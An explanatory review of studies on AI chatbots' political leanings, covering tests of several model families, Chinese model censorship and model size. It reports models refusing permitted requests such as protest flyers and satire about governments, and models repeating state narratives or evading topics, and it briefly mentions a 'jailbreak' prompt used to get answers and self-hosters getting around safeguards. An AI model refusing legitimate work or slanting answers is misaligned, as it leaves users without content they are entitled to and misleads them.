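The five models other than Grok seem to have mostly gone along with whichever proposal they were given. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from +2 (only for the proposal) to −2 (only against). These models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals pull in opposite political directions. The same models also scored above zero on life sentences for teenagers.

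This makes the comparison with Swedish parties hard to interpret. The voting advice applications code each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2. Bruinsma and colleagues define the distance between model *m* and party *p* as the average gap between the model's score *b* and the party's position over the 97 proposals for which they had both:

$$D_{m,p} = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97}\left|b_{m,i} - p_i\right|$$

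The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52. However, a model that always wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 every time, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. It would therefore be nearest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever their direction.

The differences were small. Claude was equally far from the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats, at 1.72, and GPT was slightly nearer the Sweden Democrats. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), is consistent with these distances. But a model that agreed with every proposal, whether from the left or the right, could easily have similar distances.

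### Why ChatGPT can look one-sided in one study and neutral in another

The two tests allowed OpenAI's models to write answers of very different lengths. A thirty-word answer has to leave something out, and GPT-5.5 usually left out the right-leaning argument, although Gemini managed to fit in two short arguments. In the Swedish study, a model could write up to 1,024 tokens, which is several hundred words. That leaves plenty of room for a paragraph of objections, which can be enough to move the text from "only pro" to "neutral".

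There is other evidence that format matters for GPT in particular. When Stray and colleagues asked Americans to rate its answers, liberals liked the ordinary answers more than conservatives did, but both groups were about equally pleased with answers that had a fixed paragraph for each side.

The models also differed. The Post tested GPT-5.5, while Bruinsma and colleagues tested "GPT Chat Latest", an undated name that then referred to a version of 5 May 2026. They warn that a model offered under such a name may not behave the same way later.

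The tests also covered different countries, which have different political centres. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that IssueBench, an earlier American study, used the same kind of writing tasks and found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

Both tests included a model named DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was one-sided in 70% of the Post's short answers, and in the Swedish test it wrote mainly neutral texts on only 11 of 107 proposals. Allowing longer answers therefore does not make every model balanced. Either GPT responds differently from DeepSeek to the extra length, or OpenAI's two versions differ. Asking GPT-5.5 the Post's questions with and without the word limit would show which.

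GPT's neutrality in Swedish was only a default. GPT argued against the proposal 98% of the time when the request described it as a bad idea, and in favour 83% of the time when the request described it as a good idea. The other five models followed such instructions to a similar degree.

### How far apart are the models?

If each model's score jumped about from one run to the next, a ranking of companies would be pointless. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. In late 2025 they gave 26 models three questionnaires, ten times each: the Political Compass Test and two similar tests called SapplyValues and 8 Values. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of model:

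$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_{m} 10\,(\bar{x}_m - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_{m}\sum_{r}(x_{m,r} - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here *x*ₘᵣ is the score of model *m* in run *r*, *x̄*ₘ is that model's average over its ten runs, and *x̄* is the average over all models and runs. A value of 1 would mean that every model got the same score in all ten of its runs. On the Political Compass, the value was 0.90 for the economic axis and 0.96 for the social axis, so run-to-run noise accounted for 10% and 4% of the variation.

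In summarizing this audit, Barmettler attributes under 2% of the variation to wording. That is a misreading, because Sakhawat and colleagues gave all the models the same wording, so they did not measure its effect. Röttger and colleagues moved one model's economic score by 2.4 points by rewording the question, so the share of variation explained by the choice of model would probably be lower in a test that also varied the wording.

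The audit also compares individual models rather than companies. Eight of its 26 models came from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to the small GPT-5 nano, and some of the variation is among those eight. Noise can also make close comparisons unreliable. On average, a single run of Gemini 2.5 Pro was about one point away from the model's mean position on the compass, compared with about half a point for GPT-4o.

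All but one of the models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, and none fell in its right half. However, the compass's social axis may measure cultural progressivism more than views on authority. Scores on that axis correlated clearly with SapplyValues' scale for cultural progressivism (−0.64) but hardly at all with its scale for authority (0.05). So a model that looks more libertarian than a competitor may only be more culturally progressive.

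A model's place on a questionnaire also doesn't show how it handles political material. Sakhawat and colleagues had the same models label about 1,000 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of the reference labels, which came from organisations that rate media bias. They correctly labelled 19% of far-left articles but only 2% of far-right ones. A model's economic leaning did not predict its errors on economic news (correlation 0.07).

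*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) compared eight models through role play. The models acted out 20 scenarios, such as a vote on the minimum wage or a city's decision to protect undocumented immigrants. Each scenario had four stages, with increasing pressure to take a side. Three judge models scored the answers on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative. The overall scale runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

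Seven of the models scored between +25 and +39. The eighth, Grok 4.1, scored −7.8, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.27).

Khetan and Khetan's judges gave a deliberately balanced answer +15.5, however, so the midpoint should be there rather than at zero. Measured from that point, GPT-5.4-mini's +29 is a mild lean. The order of the seven left-leaning models is also unreliable, because two tables in the paper give different overall scores. Llama is furthest left in one, and Claude in the other. The Claude model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also older than some of its competitors. Anthropic released it in February 2025, about a year before GPT-5.4-mini appeared.

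Chen and colleagues found that the models' parliamentary votes were closest to those of left-wing parties. They also placed the models and parties on a common map, using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on economics and on culture. They fitted a regression that predicts these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. On the Dutch map, the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on culture, while the country's progressive parties scored 1 to 2 on culture.

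That is closer to the centre than the models' agreement with parties would suggest. This may be partly because this kind of regression tends to place a voter who resembles no party near the average of all parties. Several of the smaller models also voted with little certainty. The exercise is of limited use for ranking companies, because the only commercial models it included from the main chatbot makers were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

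### The results side by side

The table gives the version and date for each result. Where Khetan and Khetan's two tables differ, it gives both scores.

| Company | Version | Instrument and date | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Washington Post, 30-word answers, June 2026 | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% |
| OpenAI | GPT Chat Latest (5 May 2026) | Swedish writing tasks, July–August 2026 | Mainly neutral on 77 of 107 proposals |
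| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini | Role play, published 2026 | +29.1 or +24.5 (left) |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary votes, published 2026 | Closest to left-wing parties |
| OpenAI | Several | US readers' ratings, published May 2025 | Most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Washington Post, June 2026 | Both sides in 93% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Swedish writing tasks, July–August 2026 | Mainly neutral on 43 of 107 |
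| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Role play, published 2026 | +28.4 or +14.2 (left) |
| Google | Several | US readers' ratings, published May 2025 | Not distinguishable from neutral |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Washington Post, June 2026 | Only left-leaning in 43%, both sides in 57% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Swedish writing tasks, July–August 2026 | Mainly neutral on 31 of 107 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Role play, published 2026 | +24.8 or +27.6 (left) |
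| xAI | Grok 4.3 | Washington Post, June 2026 | Only left-leaning in 40%, but the most right-leaning answers of the six |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | Swedish writing tasks, July–August 2026 | Right of the others on migration, crime and gender |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Role play, published 2026 | −7.8 or −17.8 (right) |
| xAI | Several | US readers' ratings, published May 2025 | Second most left-leaning |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Washington Post, June 2026 | Only left-leaning in 70% |
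| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Swedish writing tasks, July–August 2026 | Mainly neutral on 11 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | Role play, published 2026 | +37.3 or +21.6 (left) |
| DeepSeek | Several | US readers' ratings, published May 2025 | Not distinguishable from neutral |
| All five | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3 | Three questionnaires, late 2025 | None in the right half of the Political Compass |

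### Where the order changes

The most consistent difference is between OpenAI and Google on American questions. Readers found Google's models more neutral than OpenAI's in 2025, and Google's models gave far more two-sided answers in June 2026. Anthropic's own test of even-handedness produced the same order. In Swedish the order reversed, and GPT was neutral on far more proposals than Gemini.

Google's models often stay neutral by not taking a position. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes, in which Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused to answer nearly all of Barmettler's Swiss referendum questions.

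DeepSeek's results moved the other way. American readers couldn't distinguish its models from neutral in the spring of 2025, but a year later V4 Pro was the second most one-sided model in the Post's test. The model versions and the tests were both different, so the results may not reflect a change in DeepSeek's politics.

The ranking can also change when the test stays the same. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated their study with the major models available in late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in *AI’s Political Architecture*. Readers rated Grok as the most left-leaning, whereas an OpenAI model had held that position in the May ranking. Gemini was the only major model that readers did not see as noticeably left of centre.

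### How far is Grok an exception?

In 2025, American readers placed Grok at or near the left end, and Grok 4 was in the left half of the political compass with all the other models. The tests published in 2026 place it to the right of most or all of its competitors, but few place it right of center.

In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. It took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights. The Swedish study, which used the same version, found a similar result on a third legal gender. Twelve of Grok's texts were mostly or only in favour, 25 were neutral, 37 were mostly or only against and three were refusals, for a score of −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

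Grok also scored higher than the others on repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92 against +0.79). Its scores were more conservative than theirs on both, which rules out the explanation that it agrees with proposals more readily.

The six models differed most on a proposal to make health and school staff report undocumented migrants. Grok scored +1.22, while the other models averaged −0.03. Grok was also more favourable than the others to banning burqas and niqabs in public, to prison sentences for children and to deportation for minor offences. In the press release from Chalmers University of Technology, Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, connects this with Musk's stated wish for Grok to reflect his views more closely. The Decoder makes a similar inference from Grok's answer on transgender rights. The match between Grok's answers and Musk's views suggests a link, but it does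 not show what xAI did to the model.

The role-play result is less clear. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, but with only 20 scenarios and very uneven scores, its true average could be anywhere from about −22 to +7. *PoliticsBench* also counts moral certainty as a conservative trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal one, so a blunt style moves a model's score to the right even if its policies are the same. Grok scored by far the highest for moral certainty, at 17.9 out of 20, compared with 10.0 for Claude.

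Grok scored 7.5 for egalitarianism while every other model scored above 14, so style cannot be the whole explanation. Grok also opposed a $25 minimum wage, a carbon tax and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. GPT-5.4-mini supported all three, while Claude joined Grok in opposing the minimum wage and the halfway house.

Comparing Grok 4.3 with Swedish parties gives a rough idea of how far right it stands overall. Its average distance from the Social Democrats was 1.49, and its distance from the Moderates, the main centre-right party, was within 0.002 of that.

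## Do open-weight models and country of origin make a difference?

Neither the availability of a model's weights for download nor its developer's country seems to predict where the model falls on a left–right scale. The developer's country matters more on questions about governments, above all China's. When asked about the Chinese government, Chinese models often give the official position or don't answer.

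### Open and closed models

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024, 30 with open weights and 13 closed. Nineteen came from the United States, 17 from China, five from Europe and two from the Middle East. The researchers asked each model American survey questions about abortion, immigration, the presidential election and which party handles various issues better, ten times each. If a model didn't give a valid answer, they tried again with a "jailbreak", a prompt that tells the model to ignore its usual restrictions.

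They scored each model with a formula that rewards consistency:

$$B = \frac{N_D - N_R}{N}\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 3}\right), \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

*N* is the number of answers, of which *N*_D favour the Democratic side and *N*_R the Republican side. *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the three categories (Democratic, Republican and neutral), and *p* is the share in each category. A model that always gives the Democratic answer scores +1. One that gives six Democratic answers, three neutral and one Republican scores only +0.09, although the first part of the formula alone would give +0.5. A score near zero can therefore come from an inconsistent model as well as a neutral one.

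Both the highest and the lowest scores included American and Chinese models. The 41 models with enough valid answers averaged +0.23. Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM2.5 20B both scored the maximum of +1. The lowest scores were −0.39 and −0.37, from two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and −0.33, from China's GLM-4 9B.

Peng and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of openness, region or release date on left–right orientation. Size made no significant difference among the open models either. Centre-left was the most common category for both open models (43%) and closed ones (45%). These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 models, 11 of them closed, so the analysis could have detected only a very large difference. Barmettler found a similar result for 66 newer models, which makes the finding more credible.

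Open models gave valid answers 76% of the time on average, compared with 45% for closed models. A closed model's score is therefore more likely to be based on a small part of the questionnaire.

Region appeared to matter on less divisive subjects, such as discrimination and climate change. Models from China and the Middle East were less likely than American ones to belong to a group whose answers showed unusually strong concern about discrimination. But the estimated coefficient, −71.9, is far too large to take literally. Estimates like this usually arise when one of the groups being compared has no members in a category.

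### What can happen to a downloaded model

A downloaded model doesn't change on its own, but whoever runs it can compress it, give it a new system prompt or train it further. Compression made little difference to the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested. A new system prompt or further training can change a model's answers much more.

A downloaded model also comes without anything the developer runs alongside it, such as a filter that blocks certain prompts. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models help to spread political claims, included 200 prompts with claims critical of China. When the researchers sent them to Kimi K3 through the API of its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, a filter blocked 55 of them. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

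Two copies of the same model can behave differently depending on who hosts them. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. The answers from DeepSeek's own service differed significantly from those of a mostly Western set of comparison models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. A downloaded copy may still have some of the slant, because it includes anything encoded in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature, or pattern of internal activity, linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

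The effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned eight versions of each of four models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B). For each of four tasks, such as summarising texts or answering questions, they trained one version on political material and one on neutral material. They then compared these versions with the originals in about 2,700 runs of the Political Compass Test.

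Counting the economic and social scores separately gives 32 comparisons for each kind of training text. Political texts shifted the score significantly in 24 of them, and neutral texts in 26. For one neutral dataset, a collection of scientific summaries, the researchers repeated the training from three random starting points and got similar scores each time, so the shifts don't look like accidents of a single training run.

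These counts show that neither the original model's score nor the subject of the new training text is a good guide to a derived model's score, but they don't show how far the scores moved or in which direction. If a hospital trains Llama to summarise patient records, for example, the resulting model may score differently from Llama on the compass even though nobody gave it any political material. A published measurement of Llama would not cover the hospital's version, which would need its own run of the same test.

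Some developers alter a model's politics on purpose. Interpretic AI measured how often Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to political questions in Chinese, and in October 2026 it released a version with the censorship removed, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). No outside group had replicated the measurements by 1 November, and the company has an interest in the result because it publishes modified models.

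Training can also give a model political tendencies that nobody intended. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, describes research in which a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit some of that model's silence on sensitive subjects. American companies increasingly build on cheap, open Chinese models, so a product and the model inside it may come from different countries.

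### Left and right look much the same in China and America

Chinese and American models tend to lean the same way on ordinary left–right questions. In *Large Means Left*, DeepSeek-R1 had the middle score among the models tested on German party positions. It also did not differ significantly from the comparison models on 100 questions about American politics in the audit that found it unusual on Chinese subjects.

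Ratings of politicians show a similar pattern. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), models judged how positively a text portrayed a politician. Alibaba's Qwen-72B and Meta's Llama 3-70B both leaned towards negative judgements for right and far-right politicians and positive ones for those on the left or near the centre.

These results cover only part of politics. A Chinese model can give similar answers to Western models on taxes and abortion and still defend the Chinese government's policy in Xinjiang, which most of the questionnaires don't cover.

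### American and Chinese issues in two languages

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) separated the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the request's language. They tested two American models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. They drew 60 issues from 13,374 news articles, with 30 issues from American coverage of China and 30 from Chinese coverage of the United States. As in the Swedish study, the models received writing tasks and a judge model sorted the texts by stance. Each issue had 100 tasks, each in three phrasings and two languages, making 36,000 requests per model.

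The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

In English, all four models were more often critical than favourable on the China issues, and the Chinese models were only somewhat less critical than the American ones. Every model was more favourable in Chinese, and GPT-4o mini was much more favourable in Chinese than DeepSeek was in English. Origin mattered more on the US issues, where both American models were favourable on balance in both languages, while both Chinese models were critical.

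Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and country of origin using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions of answers differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin. This difference is statistically significant but small, and language had the larger effect mainly on China issues.

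A favourable text about an issue isn't always favourable to the country concerned. For example, one of the US issues was closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a text that welcomed this would hardly be pro-American. Two models from each country are also too few to represent all American or Chinese models. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model tested only in English will give the same answers to users in China, or to Chinese speakers elsewhere.

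### DeepSeek and the Chinese government

Direct questions produce a sharper contrast. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, most of them outside American politics. They worded each question three ways and recorded the majority answer.

Five of the questions concerned China: its treatment of minorities, human rights in Xinjiang, its rule over Tibet, its claims in the South China Sea and its construction of artificial islands. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five. The other eight models opposed it, except that Gemini and Mistral supported China's rule over Tibet and Mistral also supported its construction of artificial islands.

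On 18 of the remaining 19 issues, DeepSeek gave the same answer as most models. Like all the others, it favored Ukraine over Russia in the war and called American foreign policy imperialist. The exception was the Kuril Islands dispute, where it favored Russia over Japan, though not in every wording of the question. DeepSeek therefore differed from the other models almost only on issues involving China. The study included no other Chinese model, so it can't show whether this pattern is typical of Chinese models.

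*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same kind of loyalty in models from three countries. DeepSeek, Grok, France's Mistral and an OpenAI model rated six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably overall, and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favourably.

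DeepSeek consistently rated Macron above Xi and rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, though its ratings of Xi and of China rose when the researchers asked in Chinese. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did, and Grok rated Zelenskyy highly even though Musk publicly criticised him. These models therefore do not generally favour their home countries, and DeepSeek does so only partially.

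DeepSeek also writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked to rate Xi, it routinely wrote that it should avoid sensitive topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and its final answers did not mention them. Chang and colleagues treat this reasoning as a clue to the model's instructions. It can't prove that DeepSeek's developers told the model to avoid these topics, because a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached an answer.

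### Do models reflect the ideology of their creators?

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people rather than answer political questions. The prompts were as plain as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported.

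The researchers had labelled the people with 61 tags for political positions, such as support for the European Union or for free markets. They averaged each model's ratings for each tag to build a political profile of the model. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were relatively favourable to people tagged as supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

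The most striking contrast was between Chinese models working in Chinese and American models working in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably, while the Chinese models gave much better ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both language and origin differed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to where the developers are. Lim and Röttger's results suggest that a good part of it is due to language.

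Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive values and xAI's Grok was the least. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to Grok. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan leaned towards economic planning and was more supportive of China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds its model for the Chinese market and Alibaba builds for international users.

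The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title, since the researchers did not try to identify what caused the differences. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the gaps may reflect how models rate text rather than how they write it. Later results also rank the American models differently. Gemini was the most progressive American model in this study but has been the most neutral in several tests since 2025. Both the models and the methods have changed, and either could be the reason.

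### Refusing to answer and taking a side

A model can protect a government by not answering questions or by repeating the government's claims, and a test may detect only one of these. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the explanation that the Chinese models were just less capable.

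Origin made more difference than language in this study, while Lim and Röttger found the reverse, most likely because the two studies measured different things. Lim and Röttger asked models for help with writing, and the highest refusal rate was only 5.3%, for Qwen on China issues in Chinese. Their results therefore mainly concern slant, which may depend more on the language of the request, while refusals may depend more on the developer's rules.

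*Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (2026) reports that the Chinese government requires models to uphold "core socialist values" and pass security reviews. But Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

American models also refuse to criticise some governments. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and institutions of ten countries and territories. (The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.) Five of these, including China and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of requests about these five and 14% of requests about the others.

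The differences between models did not follow national lines.

| Model | Refusals, places that punish criticism | Refusals, other places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Llama refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 48% of the requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech, but only 8% of those about Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States. A refusal to criticise a government is therefore weak evidence that a model is Chinese, or that anyone deliberately trained it to protect that government.

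Refusals are more informative when a model answers similar requests about other subjects. *InfoOps Bench* made this comparison with 19 models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 64 for Kimi K3. If the benchmark counted prompts that Moonshot's filter blocked as refusals, they could explain up to 27.5 points of Kimi's drop. Ten of the 19 models had drops of less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China.

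Other tests examine what Chinese models say when they do answer. NIST measures the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers support. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, carried out in November 2025, found that this share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. NIST calls these censorship scores, although they measure slant. Two months earlier, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones. NIST is part of the US government, which presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI, so tests by others are a useful check.

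The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17% to 41% of their answers were balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

Chinese models also differ from one another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with ten questions on Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models failed the test, but MiniMax M2 passed five questions in Chinese and six in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 passed none in either language. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) found that some Chinese models openly criticised the government. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the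 United Nations and others.

Counting refusals alone can make a model look more open than it is. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined four generations of Qwen models that process images as well as text. Newer generations refused less often, but more of their answers presented events in the state's terms. Users may not notice that an answer follows the official account, so they may not look elsewhere as they could after a visible refusal.

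## Do bigger models lean differently from smaller ones?

A larger model often scores further left on political questionnaires than a smaller one from the same family. The pattern has clear exceptions, and part of it may arise because small models answer less consistently. Size seems to have more effect on how far a model's answers move during role-play than on which way the model leans.

### The claim that size increases left leaning

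Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) made an early version of the claim in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European Parliament election to five open-weight models: Mistral 7B, and a small and a large version of both Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models could answer "yes", "neutral" or "no". To prevent evasive answers, the researchers started each reply with "My opinion in one word:" and had the model complete it.

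Rettenberger and colleagues concluded that larger models align more closely with left-leaning parties, while smaller ones often stay neutral. In German, Llama 3 70B agreed 88% with the Greens and 21% with the right-wing AfD. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B agreed no more than 75% with any party.

The Wahl-O-Mat results suggest that neutrality depended more on the release than on size. In English, Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so often that the Wahl-O-Mat could not match it with any party, and Llama 2 70B was nearly as neutral. Neither size of Llama 3 ever answered "neutral" in English.

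A year later, *Large Means Left* quantified the claim. All three researchers from the earlier study worked on it with David Exler, and five of its seven models had also been in that study, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent confirmation. The two new models, each with about 32 billion weights, were DeepSeek-R1 and S1, an inexpensive American model trained to reason step by step. The models responded to the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for Germany's 2025 federal election, first in German and then in English translation.

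The researchers coded "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2, and calculated the agreement between party *p* and model *l* as

$$\text{Agreement}(p,l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|A_{s,p} - B_{s,l}|}{2}\right)$$

Here *A* is the party's answer to statement *s*, *B* is the model's answer, and *N* is 38. Identical answers count as 1, opposite answers as 0, and a neutral answer paired with a "yes" or "no" as one half.

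They then gave each model an imaginary Bundestag, dividing the seats among the five parliamentary groups according to the model's agreement with each. The groups have positions from −1 to +1, in the order in which they sit in the chamber: Die Linke (−1), the Social Democrats (−0.5), the Greens (0), the CDU/CSU (+0.5) and the AfD (+1). If group *i* has position *p* and *n* seats, the model's score is

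$$\theta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, n_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} n_i}$$

Suppose that a model's answers produce 24, 22, 22, 18 and 14 seats, from left to right. Its score is

$$\theta = \frac{-24 - 11 + 0 + 9 + 14}{100} = -0.12$$

In the study's terms, this model deviates 12% to the left. The actual models deviated left by an average of 9% at 7 or 8 billion weights, 14% at 32 billion and 22% at 70 billion.

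These percentages look small because even a very one-sided model gives some seats to every group. In English, Llama 3 70B's answers agreed 79% with Die Linke and 25% with the AfD, but the model scored only about −0.25. The scale also treats agreement with the Greens as centrist, although the researchers describe the party as centre-left.

### Seven models and three sizes

Individual models' scores rise less steadily than the three averages. The table gives each model's deviation to the left, calculated from the researchers' published figures for its agreement with each party.

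| Model | German | English | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| S1 32B | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 2% | 4% |

Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same score, although DeepSeek-R1 is four times as large. The average for the smallest models is low mainly because of Mistral. The other two average 12%, only two points below the 32-billion-parameter models.

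Mistral's score is hard to interpret because Mistral answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements. A model that always answers "neutral" agrees 50% with every party that takes a side on every statement. All five groups would then get equal numbers of seats, and the model would score zero regardless of how it would have answered without a neutral option.

Neutral answers also depend on the language and the prompt. S1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. Llama 2 7B was almost entirely neutral in English in 2024. In a later study, with different statements and a different prompt, it agreed 71% with Germany's animal rights party and 33% with the CDU/CSU, so it must have taken sides on many statements. Model size can't explain the change, because it was the same in both studies.

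The step from 14% to 22% also compares families as well as sizes, because both of the largest models are Llamas and neither of the 32-billion models is. The best evidence comes from the two pairs within Llama, where the mean rose from the smaller model to the larger, from 11% to 19% for Llama 2 and from 13% to 24% for Llama 3. By comparison, translating the statements moved a model's score by 3.5 points on average, and the Llama 3 models scored about 3 points further left than the Llama 2 models of similar size.

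Inconsistent answers from the smaller Llama 3 model might explain why it differs from the larger one in English. Neutral answers cannot explain the difference, because neither model gave any. Inconsistent answers from the smaller models might also explain the differences between larger and smaller Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass Test.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, larger models favoured left-wing and centrist politicians over right-wing ones more strongly than smaller models did. Their ratings of the same politician were also more consistent across languages, so greater consistency may again partly explain the stronger slant.

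*Large Means Left* also used S1 and DeepSeek-R1 to compare American and Chinese models of equal size. DeepSeek-R1 was 1.8 points closer to the centre, and the paper concluded that origin made no significant difference. However, the 32-billion-parameter versions of both models appear to be adaptations of the same Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The paper doesn't name the exact versions it used, so this is uncertain. If both were adapted from Qwen2.5, the comparison cannot show whether origin matters.

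### Where size makes little difference

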